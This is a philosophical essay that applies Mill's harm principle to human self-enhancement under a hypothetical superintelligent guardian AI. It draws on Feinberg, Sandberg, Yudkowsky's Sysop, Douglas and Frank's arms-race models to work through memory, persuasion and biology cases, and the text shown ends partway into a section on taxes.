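# Harm to others as the limit on the freedom to enhance oneself under a superintelligent guardian

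## The harm principle, self-enhancement and the idea of a guardian

Under the harm principle, others may coerce an adult only to prevent harm to other people. The English philosopher John Stuart Mill gave the principle its classic statement in *On Liberty* (1859), and liberal writers have refined or disputed it ever since.

Since the 1990s, philosophers and doctors have argued over human enhancement, which means using drugs, implants or genetic changes to make healthy people stronger, cleverer or longer-lived. They have also argued over whether a state should allow it. Under the harm principle, a natural first answer is that a state should allow enhancement unless it harms somebody else.

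That answer gets harder to apply as enhancements get more powerful, as a thought experiment shows. Suppose that an AI far more capable than any human, the guardian, could stop any act it chose but enforced only the harm principle. People living under it could rebuild their bodies and minds as they liked, and it would step in only to prevent harm to others. Somebody who has just acquired a vast memory, or a vast knowledge of viruses, has gained an ability but has so far done nothing to anyone with it. The guardian has to decide whether the acquisition alone is grounds for stepping in.

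### Mill's rule and its two halves

Mill wrote that power over an adult is rightful only "to prevent harm to others", and that the person's own good, "either physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant". He had in mind legal penalties and the pressure of public opinion. A guardian could also make a forbidden act physically impossible, which no Victorian government could do. Mill never considered that kind of power, but his wording does not exempt it.

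The first half of the principle rules out forcing a person to do something for his own good. Mill was happy for people to reason with someone who was about to do something foolish, or even to beg him not to, but they could not compel him: "Over himself, over his own body and mind, the individual is sovereign." If the guardian foresees that an implant will make its owner miserable, it may tell her so as often as she will listen, but stopping her for her own sake would be paternalism, so it must let her go ahead.

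Mill excluded children from the harm principle, along with whole "backward" societies whose members, he thought, could not yet improve through free discussion. The exclusion of these societies now reads as a defence of empire. On a fair reading, it would not also allow a superintelligence to overrule human adults, even if they all seemed like children to it. Mill's test is whether people can respond to conviction and persuasion, which does not depend on how intelligent their ruler is.

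The second half concerns conduct that affects other people. Society may consider interfering when there is, in Mill's words, "a definite damage, or a definite risk of damage" to an individual or to the public. Mill would not punish anyone simply for being drunk, but he would punish a policeman for being drunk on duty. Harm or the risk of it does not by itself justify interference, however. People sometimes behave better when left to their own discretion, and control would sometimes produce worse evils than it prevents. A person may also cause loss to others legitimately, as when one candidate beats another in an examination.

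A guardian that followed Mill would therefore first ask whether the conduct harms others or carries a definite risk of harming them. If it does not, the guardian would not interfere, no matter how much good interfering might do. If it does, the guardian would still have to ask whether stopping the conduct would be better than allowing it.

### What counts as harm

If the guardian defined harm loosely enough, it would leave people no freedom, because almost everything anyone does displeases or disadvantages somebody. In Mill's day, for example, the secretary of the temperance campaigners' Alliance claimed that the drink trade invaded his "social rights" because it stirred up disorder, created misery that he paid taxes to relieve, and surrounded him with dangers. Mill replied that this amounted to a right to have everyone else behave perfectly, which he thought "far more dangerous than any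 single interference with liberty".

Much of the later discussion uses a narrower definition, which the American legal philosopher Joel Feinberg set out in the 1980s. On this definition, a person is harmed when their interests are set back in a way that wrongs them. People have an interest in anything they have a stake in, such as their health or income. *When is Birth Unfair to the Child?* quotes Feinberg's *Harm to Others* (1984), which describes harming as "the thwarting, setting back, or defeating of an interest".

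Either part can occur without the other. Feinberg pointed out that an earthquake or a plague can ruin people, but only human beings can *invade* an interest, and a harm in the usual legal sense requires an invasion. Somebody who crosses a neighbour's field at night and leaves no trace has perhaps wronged the neighbour, but has set back none of the neighbour's interests. Neither case is a harm. A setback that wrongs nobody is a *loss*, and the distinction matters here because the guardian may act on harms but must tolerate losses.

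Whether something counts as a setback depends on the *baseline*, the situation it is compared with. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare describe the two main candidates. On the historical model, an event harms a person if it makes her worse off than she was before. On the counterfactual model, it harms her if it makes her worse off than she would have been otherwise.

Suppose a woman is recovering her sight after an operation. Her vision has risen from 20 per cent of normal in January to 50 per cent in March, and her doctors expect it to reach 90 per cent by the summer. Then a neighbour carelessly splashes a chemical into her eyes, and her recovery stops at 50 per cent. He has not set her back by the historical baseline, because she sees as well as she did the day before, but he has left her 40 percentage points worse off by the counterfactual baseline.

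Most people will favour the counterfactual baseline in that case, and it has been the more prominent view, but it also has awkward results. For example, if a rich stranger tears up a cheque that he was about to post to this woman, she is worse off than she would have been, yet it would be odd to say that he harmed her. On the second part of Feinberg's account, she suffered a loss rather than a harm, because she had no claim to the money and so nobody wronged her. In *What it means for an event to harm*, Zhou instead defends a version of the historical baseline on which an event harms someone only if it causes them to be worse off than before.

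Neither side of that debate focuses on enhancement, but the choice of baseline matters more there than almost anywhere else. Suppose enhanced scientists double everybody's income within ten years. People who would have done far better if their rivals had stayed unenhanced have suffered a setback by the counterfactual baseline, but neither they nor almost anyone else has by the historical baseline. A guardian could know all the facts about everyone's income and still reach opposite verdicts, depending on which baseline it used.

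The word "wrongs" raises a harder problem. Tahzib, in *What is the explanatory role of the harm principle*, discusses the philosopher Joseph Raz's argument that judgements about harm depend on earlier judgements about people's rights and duties. If Raz is right, nobody can use the idea of harm to work out what rights people have, because they must know the rights to identify the harms. The guardian might then measure every change in every life and still not know which changes were harms until it had some account of what people owe one another. Tahzib sorts theories partly by whether their definition of harm depends on other moral and political commitments, as Feinberg's plainly does. This dependence is a real drawback, but leaving the wrong out of the definition looks worse, since every shopkeeper who lost a customer would then count as harmed and the guardian might protect them.

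### The claim to change oneself

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* (2015) defines an enhancement as a biomedical intervention that improves human form or functioning beyond what health requires. Whether a technology counts as an enhancement therefore depends on how it is used. Surgery to strengthen a cyclist's ankle is treatment if the ankle was injured, but enhancement if the cyclist only wants a competitive advantage. The distinction is also hard to maintain, since vaccines are an accepted part of medicine but can raise the body's resistance above its normal level.

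The line between treatment and enhancement hardly matters to the guardian. An ability can harm or benefit other people in the same way whether its owner started out ill or well, and whether it came from a drug, an implant or a link to a computer. *Self-enhancement* therefore has a wider sense here and means a change that a person chooses to make to their own body or mind to raise their abilities above what they were. It does not cover parents who redesign a child or an army that orders its pilots to take a stimulant.

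Transhumanists, who think people should be free to use technology to go beyond present human limits, claim self-enhancement as a right. In *Morphological Freedom*, based on his 2001 talk, Anders Sandberg (2013) derives this right from the rights to life and to seek happiness. He argues that people can pursue neither unless they are free to act, and that this freedom is of little use if somebody else controls their bodies, so they also have a right to their own bodies. Freedom and the right to one's body together imply a right to modify the body. This right extends to the mind because thinking is not separate from the brain, and if others prevent a person from changing her brain, she cannot reach the states of mind that the change would have made possible.

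The right is negative, meaning that other people must not force a change on anyone or prevent one, but they have no duty to help. If Sandberg wants green skin, others may not stop him, but they don't have to pay for it. He limits the argument to informed, consenting adults and sets aside some troublesome cases, including deliberate changes to the brain's motivational systems.

Sandberg writes that it is never acceptable to overrule the right to modify oneself, whatever the social circumstances. Taken literally, that would forbid the guardian to block an upgrade even when the applicant had announced a plan for mass murder, though the guardian could still block the murder. His own argument does not support a right this strong, because he derives it from the right to life, which the intended victims also have.

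Sandberg's later chapter, *Morphological freedom and the limits to transforming the body*, is more moderate. It accepts that other moral duties limit the liberty, and Sandberg concedes that the right alone does little to show where those limits lie. He mostly examines limits that concern the person who changes, asking whether the risk to them is too great and whether they would still want to be who they became. He considers other people mainly when discussing disability politics and research colleagues who might feel pressure to join in dangerous self-experiments. The transhumanist case therefore lacks a developed account of when harm to others should limit the freedom to enhance oneself, which is what applying the harm principle requires.

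Sandberg's paper also contains two arguments that bear on a guardian, and they support different conclusions from its argument about rights. The first comes from Mill. Sandberg calls changing one's own body a literal "experiment in living" and says that more cautious people will later benefit from what the bold find out. Blocking an enhancement therefore also deprives other people of what they could have learned from it. Sandberg's second argument is that a government's bad decision about bodies harms the whole society, whereas an individual's mistakes stay with the individual. That is a good reason to distrust compulsory enhancement, and a reason to be nervous of any guardian. But the claim about individuals is true only because most people today cannot do much damage on their own, and powerful enough enhancement would make it false.

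### One system for everybody

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a book-length plan for building benevolent AI, describes an earlier version of the guardian in detail. In the possible future it describes, a superintelligent AI called the "Sysop", short for system operator, runs the physical world of the solar system much as an operating system runs a computer. Yudkowsky called it "a living peace treaty with the power to enforce itself". The Sysop does what people ask, including raising them to superintelligence, unless the request breaks its rules. It would refuse, for example, requests to kill someone, to take more than one's share of the solar system's resources, or to upgrade another person against their will.

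Such a system need not be intrusive. Yudkowsky suggested that a person who hated the thought of interference could do anything he wanted with any matter he controlled, until he tried to turn it into a laser aimed at somebody's house. His controls would then return an error message. Yudkowsky thought this picture rather childish, but he used it to illustrate the idea that a being with unlimited power does not have to meddle.

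Yudkowsky argued for a single guardian in reaction to *Diaspora*, a novel by Greg Egan in which most of humanity lives as software in independent, peaceful communities called polises. He did not believe in this peace, because "it only takes one aggressor to make a war". Nobody knows whether attack or defence will be stronger when technology reaches its limits, and he saw a danger in either case. If attack is stronger, a single hostile superintelligence destroys everyone it can reach. If defence is stronger, a ruler can torment minds and no outsider can help them.

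For the danger from attack he used a deck of cards. Let every new superintelligence found its own polis and most of them may well turn out good, but anyone who keeps turning over cards will sooner or later turn up the ace of spades. Yudkowsky gives no figures. The arithmetic behind the image is simple, though. If each new power has an independent chance *p* of being an aggressor, the chance that *n* of them include at least one is

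1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With *p* at one in a hundred, the chance is 63 per cent for a hundred powers and more than 99 per cent for five hundred. Better screening only delays the problem. If it lowers *p* to one in ten thousand, the chance still reaches 63 per cent at ten thousand powers.

Yudkowsky was writing about AIs, but the formula applies equally to enhanced people. If one upgraded person could overpower everyone else, then letting everyone upgrade freely would keep creating new chances for someone to do so. This argument assumes that one aggressor is enough and that nobody screens those who upgrade, and both assumptions are open to doubt. If those who already had such power could inspect each newcomer and together contain the dangerous ones, no single system would be needed, although a coalition that did this reliably would in effect be a guardian. Yudkowsky himself treated the Sysop as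 conditional on such predictions. He wrote that if someone showed that the dangers do not exist, or that a Sysop would not help, his reason for expecting one would go away.

The one difference between the Sysop and the guardian is that the Sysop's rules come from whatever its benevolent design implies, while the guardian enforces only the harm principle. The rule about resources shows that this difference can be large. Taking more than one's share harms other people only if they are entitled to the rest, which requires that someone has already divided up the solar system. Yudkowsky suggested one six-billionth for each person alive. That is sensible, but no one could derive it from the harm principle, as one would expect from Raz's argument.

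### Five ways to harm others by improving oneself

Well-known critics of enhancement, including Francis Fukuyama, Leon Kass and Michael Sandel, have complained that it is unnatural or that it expresses a wish for mastery over oneself. Thomas Douglas (2015), in *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View*, noticed that none of these complaints clearly identifies a harm to anyone else. That is a serious omission for a liberal, so he assembled the harm-based case himself and found five ways one person's enhancement might harm others.

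Enhancement most clearly harms others when someone deliberately uses it to do harm. The US Air Force has approved modafinil, a drug that helps people function without sleep, for its pilots. The aim of combat is generally to harm the enemy, so a drug that makes pilots more effective will tend to increase the harm they do. Even in this case, the enhancement harms no one until a pilot flies a mission.

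An athlete or student who takes an effective drug puts rivals at a disadvantage. Douglas counts this as harm, using the word more broadly than Feinberg did, but he doubts that there is always reason to avoid it. His example is Jane, who cannot afford the latest textbook that her classmates all have, but has access to a cognitive enhancer that they are not using. If she takes it, they do worse by comparison, but their lead was arguably already unfair. In Feinberg's terms, they seem to suffer a loss rather than a harm.

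Douglas describes two ways in which voluntary enhancement may also lead to enhancement under pressure. Rivals may have to enhance themselves just to keep their position, which he calls a soft form of coercion. Or a government may see how productive the enhanced have become and make the treatment compulsory, much as belief in the economic benefits of primary schooling helped to make it compulsory. In the second case, it is hard to blame the first users for the government's wrong, and a guardian could block the compulsion while leaving the volunteers alone.

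Fourth, enhancement might weaken the restraints that keep people from harming each other. The enhanced could become so different from everyone else that they no longer sympathise with them, or a person could remove such restraints directly. Douglas imagines soldiers with an enhanced ability to forget, who commit one atrocity after another without suffering for it afterwards, and a businessman who suppresses his own altruism to become more efficient. A survey that Sandberg reports gives this worry a little support. Between 35 and 54 per cent of the students were willing to enhance traits such as reflexes, rote memory or mathematical ability, but only 13 per cent would enhance their empathy and 9 per cent their kindness. The students were answering a hypothetical question, and declining to become kinder is not the same as choosing to become crueller. Still, if people choose their own enhancements,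 their abilities may well grow faster than their concern for others.

The last and strangest item on the list concerns exclusion from political institutions. Adults now run institutions that children and some cognitively disabled adults cannot take part in, and most people think this permissible. By the same reasoning, beings with vastly greater abilities might be entitled to set up institutions too complicated for ordinary humans. Others could then permissibly exclude the unenhanced, and Douglas suggests that this greater liability to harm is itself a kind of harm. This fits Feinberg's definition badly, because if the exclusion is permissible, it wrongs nobody and is therefore a loss but not a harm. Any harm would have to lie in the earlier step that made the exclusion permissible, and it is not obvious who took that step or whom they wronged.

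Douglas was testing what the philosopher Allen Buchanan had named the "conclusive reasons view", the view that the reasons against enhancement are so obviously decisive that nobody needs to weigh them against the reasons in favour. He concludes that the five harms provide better reasons than the critics' usual ones, but still not obviously decisive ones. Some enhancements may harm no one, in which case a state could allow enhancement in general and prohibit particular kinds. Enhancement can also benefit people who don't use it, through lower prices, faster science and better chances against pandemics or climate change.

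An opponent might appeal to the strong precautionary principle, which holds that a serious risk settles the matter whatever the benefits. Douglas thinks an objection from Neil Manson and Cass Sunstein defeats this principle. If someone applies it only to the proposed action, they will reject that action even when every alternative, including doing nothing, is more dangerous. If they apply it to all the options, they may have to reject every one, which is impossible because something will happen in any case. Enhancement is very probably a case of this second kind, since forbidding it also has serious risks. People may fail to solve some global problem in time, or they may enhance themselves underground and without safeguards. A weaker version of the principle, which only gives risks more weight than benefits, does yield guidance, but it requires the weighing that the opponent hoped to avoid.

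Douglas argues that enhancement can prevent or correct injustices as well as cause them, so its benefits can't be dismissed as mere conveniences. A drug that curbed impulsive violence would prevent unjust attacks. If a racist government had shut a minority out of school, adult teaching combined with a drug that improved learning could restore some of what its members had lost. He thinks the critics' most promising argument is that the harms will outweigh the benefits. That may be true, but someone would have to estimate both to show it.

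Douglas is asking about a general policy towards enhancement. The guardian judges requests one at a time and knows far more than any legislature, so it would have even less excuse for a blanket ban. The point about precaution also applies to the guardian, because every refusal has risks. The balancing of harms against benefits doesn't apply directly. Under Mill's rule, the guardian weighs them only if an upgrade harms or endangers someone, so an upgrade that does neither needs no benefits to justify it.

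### Three requests

Three invented requests illustrate how these considerations can lead to different conclusions. In each, an adult already has the means to carry out the upgrade and asks only that the guardian not stop it, so a refusal would be interference, not just a failure to help.

In the *memory case*, a law graduate wants near-perfect recall of everything she reads. She is about to take an examination in which 400 candidates will compete for 50 posts. Without the upgrade she would come about 80th, and with it she will come third. Only the candidate who would have come 50th will miss out on a post because of her, since he now comes 51st. He is worse off than he would have been, though no worse off than he was the day before. Whether he has suffered a harm or only a loss depends on what the candidates were entitled to expect of the contest. It may also matter how the other 399 respond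 when they hear about her.

The *persuasion case* concerns a town councillor who wants to become far more persuasive than anyone else alive. He will not lie to or threaten anyone, but he will be able to tell from a listener's face and voice which argument, in which words, will persuade that listener. The request is awkward for Mill because he recommended persuasion in place of force. Mill also left people free to do together whatever they agreed to with their "free, voluntary, and undeceived consent". The councillor does not deceive his listeners, but it is much less clear that their consent is still free, since hardly any of them could have resisted him. Any damage may be to elections and public argument, without giving any single listener much to complain about.

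In the *biology case*, a retired teacher wants the skill of an entire biology laboratory so that she can look for a cure for her brother's rare disease. With the same skill she could make a pathogen that kills millions of people, though she has no wish to. She is still asking for a *dangerous capability*, an ability that lets one person or a small group do grave harm to many, and her good character is a weaker reason to grant it than it seems. If the guardian agrees, it will struggle to refuse the next thousand applicants who seem just like her, which raises the problem of Yudkowsky's deck of cards.

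The guardian has a choice that human governments mostly lack. It could *block the enhancement*, so that the teacher never gains the skill, or it could let her have the skill, watch what she does with it, and *block the act* if she ever starts on the pathogen. The Sysop treats the man with the laser in the second way, letting him do as he likes with his own matter until he aims the laser at a house. But a skill is harder to contain than a laser, because the teacher could explain what she knows to somebody else, and the guardian would then have to watch them both.

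## Losing to an enhanced rival, and arms races in cognition

In the memory case, one candidate misses out on a post because the law graduate improved her recall before the examination. Mill discussed this kind of loss in *On Liberty*. He wrote that whoever succeeds "in an overcrowded profession, or in a competitive examination" gains from the wasted effort and disappointment of others, but he held that the disappointed competitors have no legal or moral right to be spared this suffering. He thought society should step in only when somebody has won by fraud, treachery or force.

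By this standard, the candidate in 51st place has suffered a loss but not a harm, so the guardian must let the graduate have her upgrade. The answer changes if the rules bar enhanced candidates and she hides her upgrade, because she then wins by fraud and the other candidate's loss becomes a harm.

Mill did not dismiss the losers' interests. He defended free competition because he thought it served "the general interest", and he conceded that many conflicts of this kind come from bad institutions. His defence therefore depends partly on the factual claim that people do better overall when they compete undeterred. It would not cover any contest that left all the competitors worse off.

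### Hockey helmets and elk antlers

The Cornell economist Robert Frank argues in *The Darwin Economy* (2011) that many contests leave all the competitors worse off. He agrees with libertarians that government should restrict people only to prevent unacceptable harm to others, and then as lightly as possible, but he counts more things as harm than they do.

His best-known example comes from another economist, Thomas Schelling. Ice hockey players skate without helmets when the choice is theirs, yet in a secret ballot they vote, often unanimously, to make helmets compulsory. A player without a helmet sees and hears a little better, and may frighten his opponents. The opponents then take off their own helmets to restore the balance, and in the end nobody has an advantage and everybody is more likely to be injured. Warning the players would not change this, because they already know the risk.

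Farnam Street's *The Darwin Economy*, an online digest of Robert Frank's book of the same name, reproduces a passage in which he applies Mill's principle directly. He argues that a player without a helmet harms his rivals by making them less likely to win, and that nothing milder than a rule will prevent this. The rule would be unjustified if it did even more harm, but he says whether it would is "a simple practical question".

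In Darwin's theory, a trait can spread because it helps individuals compete, whether or not it helps the group. A bull elk's antlers, which can span more than four feet and weigh more than forty pounds, help him beat other bulls but slow him down when wolves chase him into dense woodland. If every bull's antlers shrank by half, each fight would end as before and more bulls would escape the wolves. Keener eyesight also spread among hawks because it gave individual birds an advantage, but Frank points out that it made hawks in general better hunters. Better memory is like the antlers if it only helps people outdo each other in examinations, but more like the hawks' eyesight if it also makes them better lawyers.

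Libertarian reviewers accepted more of this than he had expected. David Henderson, writing for the Cato Institute, found the point about helmets convincing and said he had never heard a libertarian complain about such rules, since a league that requires helmets is exercising its freedom of association. In *Another Fatal Conceit*, Michael Shermer (2012) wrote that he had been a competitive cyclist in the 1980s and had helped design a helmet that professionals refused to wear. He was relieved when the sport's governing body made helmets compulsory, because he had wanted to wear one all along.

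Neither reviewer would let a government do the same to a whole society. Henderson's reason is that a player who dislikes a league's rules need not play under them. A professional has less choice, since there is only one National Hockey League, but he can still take up other work, whereas nobody could leave the territory of a guardian that governed everyone.

Jack Vromen (2012), in *Challenging the Libertarian Mind*, finds a deeper disagreement about whether Mill's principle covers *indirect harm*. The hockey player harms his rivals indirectly, because he makes it harder for them to win but doesn't attack them or take anything from them. A libertarian reads Mill's principle as protecting people's rights, and nobody has a right to easy victories. Vromen thinks the argument shows how much people would give up by sticking to libertarian principles, but doubts that it will convert anyone who holds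 them.

Part of the argument also helps the other side. Vromen describes how the argument draws on the economist Ronald Coase, who observed that harms such as smoke are reciprocal. A factory's smoke harms the farmer next door, but stopping the smoke harms the factory. In the same way, the graduate's rival loses a post if she upgrades, and she loses it if her upgrade is blocked for his sake. Adding up these losses does not settle which person has to give way.

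An objection by the economist David Friedman, which Henderson reports for the Cato Institute, seems more damaging. If people care about their relative income, they can improve it by earning more or by making everybody else poorer, so the rich ought to favour grinding down the poor. The reply that this showed "a curiously dark conception of human nature" does not answer the objection.

The graduate in the examination could improve her rank by sharpening her own memory or by slipping her rival a drug that dulls his. Either act might lower his chances by the same amount. If his lower chances were all that mattered, the two acts would be equally bad, which hardly anyone believes. Feinberg's requirement that a harm must wrong somebody explains the difference, because the rival has a right that she not tamper with his brain but no right to stop her from altering her own. This is a better explanation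 than that the drug destroys an ability while the upgrade creates one. That explanation fails in a pure arms race, where the complaint about arms races is strongest, because the new ability is useless except for winning.

### The memory case as a game

How bad such a race is depends on what the upgrade does besides helping someone win. In a simple model, two equally good candidates compete for one remaining post, which is worth 100 to either of them. Upgrading means a loss of 30 in money, time and side effects. Each candidate has an even chance unless only one of them upgrades, in which case that candidate always wins.

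If neither upgrades, each can expect half of 100, or 50. If only the graduate upgrades, she gets the post and has 70 left after the cost of 30, while her rival gets 0. If both upgrade, they are equals again, and each expects 50 minus 30, or 20.

The graduate gains 20 by upgrading, whatever her rival does. If he abstains, she gets 70 instead of 50, and if he upgrades, she gets 20 instead of 0. He faces the same choice. Both therefore upgrade and end up with 20 each, although they would have had 50 each if both had abstained. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It can arise without malice or stupidity when two people each want the post and cannot rely on the other to hold back.

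More rivals can make the waste worse. Take the full examination, with 400 candidates for 50 posts, and suppose that all 400 are equally good. If *k* of them upgrade, and *k* is at least 50, each of those has a chance of 50/*k* and expects

5,000/*k* − 30

This stays above zero until *k* passes 166. At that point 166 people together spend 4,980, almost the full value of the posts, to compete for posts worth 5,000, and the other 234 have no chance of winning one.

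So far the upgrade has helped only with the examination. A better memory might also help its owner learn languages or enjoy novels. Let *b* be the benefit that each upgrade brings its user regardless of what the rival does.

| | Graduate expects | Rival expects |
|---|---|---|
| Neither upgrades | 50 | 50 |
| Only the graduate upgrades | 70 + *b* | 0 |
| Only the rival upgrades | 0 | 70 + *b* |
| Both upgrade | 20 + *b* | 20 + *b* |

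Both candidates do better with the upgrade than without it when 20 + *b* is more than 50, so when *b* is more than 30. The race is wasteful for them only when *b* is below 30. Above 30, each of them would want the upgrade even if there were no examination and no rival.

Upgrades may also benefit people outside the contest, such as the lawyers' future clients. If each upgrade is worth *t* in total to these outsiders, the total for everyone is 100 when neither candidate upgrades and 40 + 2*b* + 2*t* when both do. Upgrading is then better overall whenever *b* + *t* is more than 30. Suppose that *b* is 10 and *t* is 25. Each candidate ends up with 30 instead of 50, so both would vote to ban the upgrade, but outsiders gain 50, which is more than the 40 that the candidates lose between them. The candidates' votes are good evidence of how the race affects them but poor evidence of how it affects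 everyone, because outsiders have no vote.

Shermer makes a related point about status. He cites the psychologist Geoffrey Miller's theory that people's attempts to impress potential mates produced much of human art, music and humour, and suggests that science may have come about similarly. The theory is speculative, but it illustrates how a contest can burden the people in it while greatly benefiting others. If the graduate were a medical researcher, *t* could easily be larger than all the other numbers in the model.

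### How positional is intelligence?

For any real upgrade, the size of *b* depends partly on whether people want to be clever or to be cleverer than others. The economist Fred Hirsch coined the term *positional good* for a good whose value to its holder depends on how much of it others have. Frank, in *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses* (2005), uses two choices to illustrate that houses are more positional than holidays. Most people say they would rather have a house of 3,000 square feet among houses of 2,000 than one of 4,000 among houses of 6,000. But most would also rather have four weeks' holiday when others have six than two weeks when others have one.

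Sara Solnick and David Hemenway asked people to make choices of this kind in a survey published in 1998. According to the extracts in Overcoming Bias' *Mea Culpa*, intelligence and physical attractiveness were among the most positional goods, and holiday time was the least positional. In a 2005 follow-up, health and safety were among the least positional, and respondents' age, sex and income made no significant difference.

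Together these results are a bad sign. Frank argues that an arms race starts only when position matters more for one good than for the goods people give up to get it. If countries cared as much about their relative standard of living as about their relative military strength, they would have no reason to spend too much on weapons. People who care about their rank in intelligence but not about their rank in health will tend to give up too much health for intelligence. Frank describes a similar race among parents who take riskier jobs for higher pay to afford a house near a good school. When enough parents do this, house prices rise, and half of the children still go to the worse half of the schools.

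People answering a survey, however, are choosing between imaginary worlds, and may say that rank matters without being made happier by it. Nikolaev and McGee (2016), in *Relative Verbal Intelligence and Happiness*, looked for an effect on happiness itself, using the General Social Survey, which has interviewed representative samples of Americans since 1972. They compared the score of each respondent who had taken a ten-word vocabulary test with the average for people of the same age group, sex and state. With social and economic background held constant, they estimated that more than 40 per cent of those at the top of their group would call themselves "very happy", against 24 per cent of those at the bottom.

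The summary statistics give reason to doubt that this is strong evidence of a positional effect. The relative scores have a standard deviation of 2.03 and the raw scores one of 2.14, so differences between the groups' averages account for only about a tenth of the variation. People who score well for their group have nearly always scored well in absolute terms too, and the gap in happiness could come from having a large vocabulary as easily as from having a larger one than others in the group. Nikolaev and McGee also mention more direct evidence from another study by Nikolaev, in which people reported less satisfaction with their lives as the education of their reference group rose. If others' enhancement has the same effect, those who stay as they are will feel worse off even though they have lost no ability.

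The evidence supports treating intelligence as partly positional, but it does not show whether *b* is above or below the cost of any particular upgrade. The answer will vary from person to person. If someone who only wants to pass one exam and someone who loves languages bought the same memory upgrade at the same price, *b* could be above that price for one of them and below it for the other.

### Pressure to keep up

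If the model is right, people who would rather not enhance themselves will do so because others have. Researchers have mostly looked for this among students who take prescription stimulants to study. *Evaluating the drivers of and obstacles to the willingness to use cognitive enhancement drugs* (Sattler, Mehlkop and colleagues, 2014) reports the largest experiment discussed here, with 2,877 students at four German universities. The researchers described an imaginary drug to each student, varying its effects, risks and price, how many of the student's peers used it, and what those peers thought of it. Students were more willing to take the drug if many of their peers did, and less willing if people around them strongly disapproved. But 65.3 per cent refused to take it at all. In an earlier survey that Sattler and colleagues cite, 66 per cent said they would probably not use stimulants for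 this purpose even if others did.

Swiss students' views were similarly mixed. In *Swiss University Students' Attitudes toward Pharmacological Cognitive Enhancement*, 56 per cent agreed that such drugs might raise the level of performance required at university, but in a previous study by the same group, fewer than 3 per cent thought other people's use was enough to justify their own. *The Use of Prescription Drugs, Recreational Drugs, and "Soft Enhancers" for Cognitive Enhancement among Swiss Secondary School Students* found that 58.2 per cent of pupils who felt more pressure to perform had used some substance to enhance their thinking, against 50.2 per cent of the rest. The gap is small, and pressure may not be the cause, since struggling pupils may both feel more pressure and look for more help.

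A student in a focus group for *Towards a Moral Ecology of Pharmacological Cognitive Enhancement in British Universities* said that if he had five friends and was the only one not taking the drugs, he would feel more inclined to take them. In his example, noticing what his friends do is enough to create this pressure, even though nobody argues with him or makes fun of him.

The guardian's subjects would probably feel more pressure than these studies suggest. Existing drugs have modest and uncertain effects, and Sattler and colleagues found that students were more willing to take a drug when its promised effect was larger and more certain, and less willing when side effects were more likely or the price was higher. A safe and cheap upgrade that reliably gave near-perfect recall would remove most of the reasons for refusing. Pressure can also build around an upgrade that doesn't work, because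 candidates have the same motive to buy it if they merely believe it has given their rivals an edge. *tDCS for Memory Enhancement*, which discusses a device that passes a weak current through the scalp, argues that implicit coercion requires public acceptance and either widespread use or use by a highly successful minority, but does not require the device to be effective.

"Coercion" may be the wrong word for this, although it is common in the literature and Douglas too spoke of a soft form of it. Coercing someone usually involves threatening to make him worse off unless he does what you want. The graduate's rival is under real pressure, but she makes no threat and does not want him to upgrade, since she gets 70 + *b* if he abstains and only 20 + *b* if he follows her.

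An employer who tells a surgeon to take a stimulant or lose her job is in a different position, because he is using a threat to make her comply. *Attitudes toward pharmacological cognitive enhancement*, a review of the research, distinguishes such direct demands from indirect peer pressure. Its evidence suggests that few people would side with the employer. In one survey of 80 British students, only one agreed that people such as pilots and doctors might have a moral obligation to enhance their performance, and 44 per cent completely disagreed. Whether the guardian may intervene depends on what the surgeon is entitled to. If her contract guarantees her the job without that condition, dismissing her would wrong her, and the guardian could prevent it. If a new hospital openly recruits only surgeons who take the drug, her claim is much weaker.

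Even so, pressure that coerces nobody can leave people with bad options. If the only way to earn a living were to win one of the 50 posts, a candidate who refused the upgrade might go hungry. The problem would then be that food depended on examination rank, and blocking the graduate's upgrade would only change who went hungry.

### The racers' own wish to be bound

The hockey rule has three justifications. It spares players a disadvantage that others would impose on them, it prevents a waste that hurts the whole league, and the players themselves have asked for it. These are easy to confuse in hockey because all three support the rule, but in the memory case each has to be judged separately.

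The harm principle does not justify restricting memory enhancement merely to spare rivals who lose to an enhanced person. If that person wins without fraud or force, the rival's loss does not count as harm under the principle.

Preventing waste is a more attractive reason to intervene, since the guardian can see that two candidates who end up with 20 each could have had 50. But if neither candidate is wronging the other, a guardian that stops them both is improving their lives against their will, which the harm principle forbids. It would also have to decide what a good memory is worth to the person who has it, a judgement Mill left to that person.

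The racers' own wish is a much better ground, and Mill himself supplied the argument in *Principles of Political Economy* (1848). He wrote that people sometimes need the law "to give effect to" their judgement of their own interests, because they can act on it only together. In his example, factory workers could cut their hours from ten to nine and earn as much, or nearly as much, as before if they all did so. A worker who did this alone would lose his job or a tenth of his wages. If nearly everyone else worked nine hours, he could earn an extra hour's pay by working ten. Mill did not object to a few people doing this, but he expected so many to follow that the rest would have to return to ten hours for no more money than they had originally earned. Only a legal penalty could then keep the working day at nine hours. Mill was not recommending such a law, but showing that it could be justified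 without claiming to know the workers' interests better than they did.

The two candidates are in the position of Mill's workers. If they both agree not to upgrade before the examination and ask the guardian to hold them to it, the guardian overrides nobody's judgement by enforcing the agreement. The agreement also changes what counts as harm. Winning with an upgrade would otherwise have been fair, but a candidate who promises not to upgrade and then does so in secret defrauds the other, and the harm principle allows the guardian to prevent that.

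It is much harder to say what should happen to a candidate who refuses to agree. Someone for whom *b* is 60 expects 80 if both candidates upgrade and 50 if neither does, so she has good reason to refuse. If the other 399 of the 400 candidates want a ban, they may bind themselves to it, but they may not impose it on her merely because her success would disappoint them. Mill does not deal with this problem in his example, although his law would also have stopped a worker who really preferred ten hours.

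Unlike the other candidates, the examiners decide who may sit the examination, so they can admit only people who have promised not to upgrade. A candidate with an enhanced memory can then keep it and look for a post elsewhere, much as a player who refuses to wear a helmet can leave the league. If one board controls every legal post in the country, this is a harsh choice, and the case for letting several boards set different rules becomes stronger. In a review for the Cato Institute, Henderson quotes a reply to Friedman that says concerns about position seem to be "largely local in nature", and he observes that the remedies should then be local too. Examination boards, professions and clubs could each decide whether to restrict upgrades among their members, and the guardian would only have to stop people cheating.

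### A tax instead of a ban

Frank generally prefers taxes to prohibitions. He compares wasteful competition to pollution and says taxing pollution achieved the desired cuts for about one-eighth of what direct regulation would have cost.

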